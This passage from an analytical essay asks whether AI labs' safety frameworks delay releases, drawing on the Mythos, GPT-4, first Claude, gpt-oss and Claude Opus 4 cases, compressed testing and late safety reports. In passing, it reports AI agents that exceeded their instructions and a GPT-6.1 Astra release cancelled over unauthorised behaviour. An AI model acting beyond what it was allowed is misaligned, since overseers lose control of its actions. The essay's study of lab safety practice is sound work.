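These figures depend heavily on the forecasters' assumptions and describe capabilities, not releases. But they illustrate how a delay at one stage can nearly disappear at the next, as in the earlier example where testing overlapped with the training of the next model.

A simple comparison with Anthropic's own past could hide the delay. Ortutay reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a project that took twelve weeks in 2025 would take six in 2026. A six-week delay would double that to twelve, so the comparison would show no change.

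### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic's longest recent delay was to its Mythos-class models. Amodei has said that the company first had them in February 2026 but did not release them to general customers until June, after it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access to a few partners in cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports this account, which comes from a list of nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt the company commercially. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

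This delay resembles an if-then commitment, in that the model had a dangerous capability and Anthropic waited until the missing safeguard was ready. It is the best candidate for a case in which a safety framework delayed a release. But Amodei presented the delay as the company's choice, and it began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its broader pause commitment, so a strict promise to wait can't have been the only cause.

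Without the safeguards work, Anthropic could presumably have sold the models months earlier, though perhaps not in February, since any new model needs some preparation. Rivals made progress in the meantime, and Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic still made major releases more often in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, because it kept releasing other models while this class was delayed. An analyst who looked only at the gaps between releases could easily miss the longest safety delay for which Anthropic has published dates.

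### Delays before 2026

Labs were delaying models for safety before safety frameworks existed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It said at the launch that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. Forecasters hired by the company thought that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of speeding up an AI race, according to its report on GPT-4's risks. OpenAI didn't wait that long, and Microsoft revealed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for weeks before the launch.

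OpenAI also used those seven months to make the model more useful, and any lab would have needed some of that time, so not all of it was delay.

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei chose further internal testing because he was so worried about the consequences of releasing it. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the delay lasted roughly six months. He said the company wasn't sure the technology was safe and didn't want to be the one to start a race.

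OpenAI started the race anyway when it launched ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic decided to hold Claude back. Claude became available in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. Amodei believes the wait had real commercial consequences for Anthropic. The wait probably delayed the public release of capable chatbots by about three months at most, since a rival was nearly ready. The case matters for release cadence mainly because Anthropic waited half a year even though it had no framework at the time.

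The next delay was much shorter. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years, saying that researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, days before the planned launch, he postponed it again, this time for extra safety tests. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

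The gpt-oss release at least had a planned date. The reason for its delay is also convincing, because a lab can't take back weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and checked whether it reached the High level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework therefore shaped the tests, but Altman didn't say that it required the delay. There is no sign that the extra tests delayed GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss.

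The launch of Claude Opus 4 is the main example of a safety framework changing a release without a known delay. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which were ready by that day and had not been switched on for an earlier model. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological and other weapons, but its policy required the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

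The safeguards were ready partly because Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch. The standard no longer required protecting the model's weights against some insiders with access to the systems that handle them. It isn't public whether the old wording would have delayed the launch. An analyst who saw only an on-time release with the required safeguards would attribute it to early preparation, and might overestimate how much that preparation helped.

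### Shorter tests and late safety reports

Testing at OpenAI seems to have become shorter since the company adopted its safety framework, whereas one would expect it to become longer if frameworks forced labs to take more time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

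OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. This may be true, and a lab that releases a major model every few weeks has less new behaviour to examine each time than it did with GPT-4. But automated tests mostly find what their designers thought to look for, so automation is a weak answer to the tester's point that some discoveries took two months.

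A similar complaint had appeared earlier, in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date that managers had already set. The company said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI had published its framework seven months before the report.

Safety documents have also come out after the models they describe:

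| Model or product | First public access | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None of its own |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

Google said it considered the first Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate safety report because it was not a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a lab may finish testing before release and write up the results afterwards. But it does mean that the labs were not treating publication as a condition of release, so waiting to publish can't have delayed these models.

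Neither these cases nor the announced delays are a representative sample, since the cases come from complaints and the delays are ones that reflect well on the companies. The cases are enough to reject the idea that adopting a framework reliably lengthens testing. But they don't establish how long OpenAI would have tested its models in 2025 without a framework, which could have been even less time.

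### When a rival goes first

Some frameworks also let a lab relax its requirements because of what other labs do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

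Google DeepMind's early versions are vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold and Anthropic's condition about competitors, both described earlier, also depend on what other developers do.

The argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, a lab that delays loses money and protects nobody. This is reasonable when another lab has already released the capability without safeguards. It is weaker when labs only expect each other to release it, because each can then use the others as its reason not to wait.

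Under these clauses, a commitment's effect depends on rivals' releases. A framework could delay a lab while it is ahead and have no effect once another lab has released something similar. A statistical test that estimated a single hazard ratio would average the two situations. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment would help by giving analysts a date on which the commitment changed. But a lab can also avoid adjusting its commitment by finding that its model never crossed a threshold.

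### Delays that nobody announces

Public cases are a poor guide to the average effect, and they can mislead in either direction. In this invented example, a lab makes eight major releases. It delays one by 40 days for safety reasons and announces it. It delays three others by 20 days each and keeps quiet, and the remaining four are on time. The average delay per release is

$$\frac{40 + 3 \times 20}{8} = 12.5 \text{ days}$$

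Someone who took the announced case as typical would put the figure at 40 days. Someone who assumed that the lab announces every delay would put it at 40/8, or 5 days. If the gaps would otherwise average 60 days, the hazard is constant and each delay lengthens a gap in full, the three figures correspond to very different hazard ratios:

| Basis | Average delay | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The announced delay, taken as typical | 40 days | 0.60 |
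| All delays | 12.5 days | 0.83 |
| Announced delays only, spread over all releases | 5 days | 0.92 |

Treating announced delays as typical exaggerates how much safety work slows AI releases if most releases are on time, but counting only announced delays underestimates the effect if labs keep most delays private.

There is some evidence of private delays. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough for release. People at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

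OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

A lab may have a stronger model that it hasn't released yet for reasons other than safety. Every lab needs time to turn a trained model into a product, and labs also miss their schedules for ordinary technical reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was due to safety work unless they know when training ended and when the product was otherwise ready.

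Announcing a safety delay can also benefit a company financially. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of Amodei's essay. Many things can move a share price, but a company that expects such a reaction has less reason to keep a delay quiet. A rise in announced delays in late 2026 could therefore come partly from labs disclosing more of their delays.

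### Three explanations

This record has at least three possible interpretations. Frameworks may cause the delays, or incidents and public pressure may. Alternatively, frameworks may make labs do the safety work earlier, so that no delay appears.

| Case | What the lab put off | Length | Framework in force | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release | Part of seven months | No | Safety and alignment work |
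| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release | Roughly six months | No | Uncertain safety; fear of starting a race |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Release | About three weeks | Yes | Extra safety tests |
| Mythos-class models, 2026 | General release | About four months | Yes | Cyber safeguards not ready |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release, then cancelled | Successor after 50 days | Yes | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Yes | Weight security and alignment |

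The record contains little evidence that frameworks cause the delays. None of the stated reasons is a framework clause, and two of the longest waits came before any lab had a framework. A framework can still contribute to a delay without anyone citing it, because it creates the tests that reveal a problem and gives the people who run them a role in the launch decision. The Mythos delay and the November pause over misuse filters both look like what a framework is meant to produce.

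Incidents and public pressure are a better fit for the delays of autumn 2026. OpenAI's training pause followed directly from its disclosures about agents that had exceeded their instructions. Amodei denies that an incident caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, but the company was under pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe lab.

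The two companies also acted within about two months of each other, although they had adopted different frameworks in 2023. This suggests a shared cause, possibly public pressure or the models' growing capabilities. Amodei's first reason for slowing down, in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. More capable models could lead to more incidents, protest and delays at the same time.

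A hazard model can't establish whether safety commitments delay releases. Its calendar baseline would account for a slowdown that affected every lab, but if only the American labs slowed down for some other reason, the estimate would include that slowdown as an effect of their safety frameworks.

The strongest evidence for the third explanation is Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards were working on launch day. Anthropic's claim that its policy pushed it to build filters early is also consistent with it. But it can't fully explain the record, because Anthropic found in late 2026 that its filters were not good enough for the next models and had to delay launches. An absence of delay is also equally consistent with the lab relaxing the requirement in time or never intending to wait.

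Labs' internal dates for safeguard work and planned launches would help separate these accounts. If a lab starts building a safeguard months before a model needs it, and starts earlier than it did before adopting its framework, the framework is leading the lab to do that work sooner. If the work starts only after an incident, the incident is the better explanation. If a lab holds back a finished model until a safeguard named in its framework is ready, and can show when it would otherwise have launched, that would be real evidence that the framework delayed the release.
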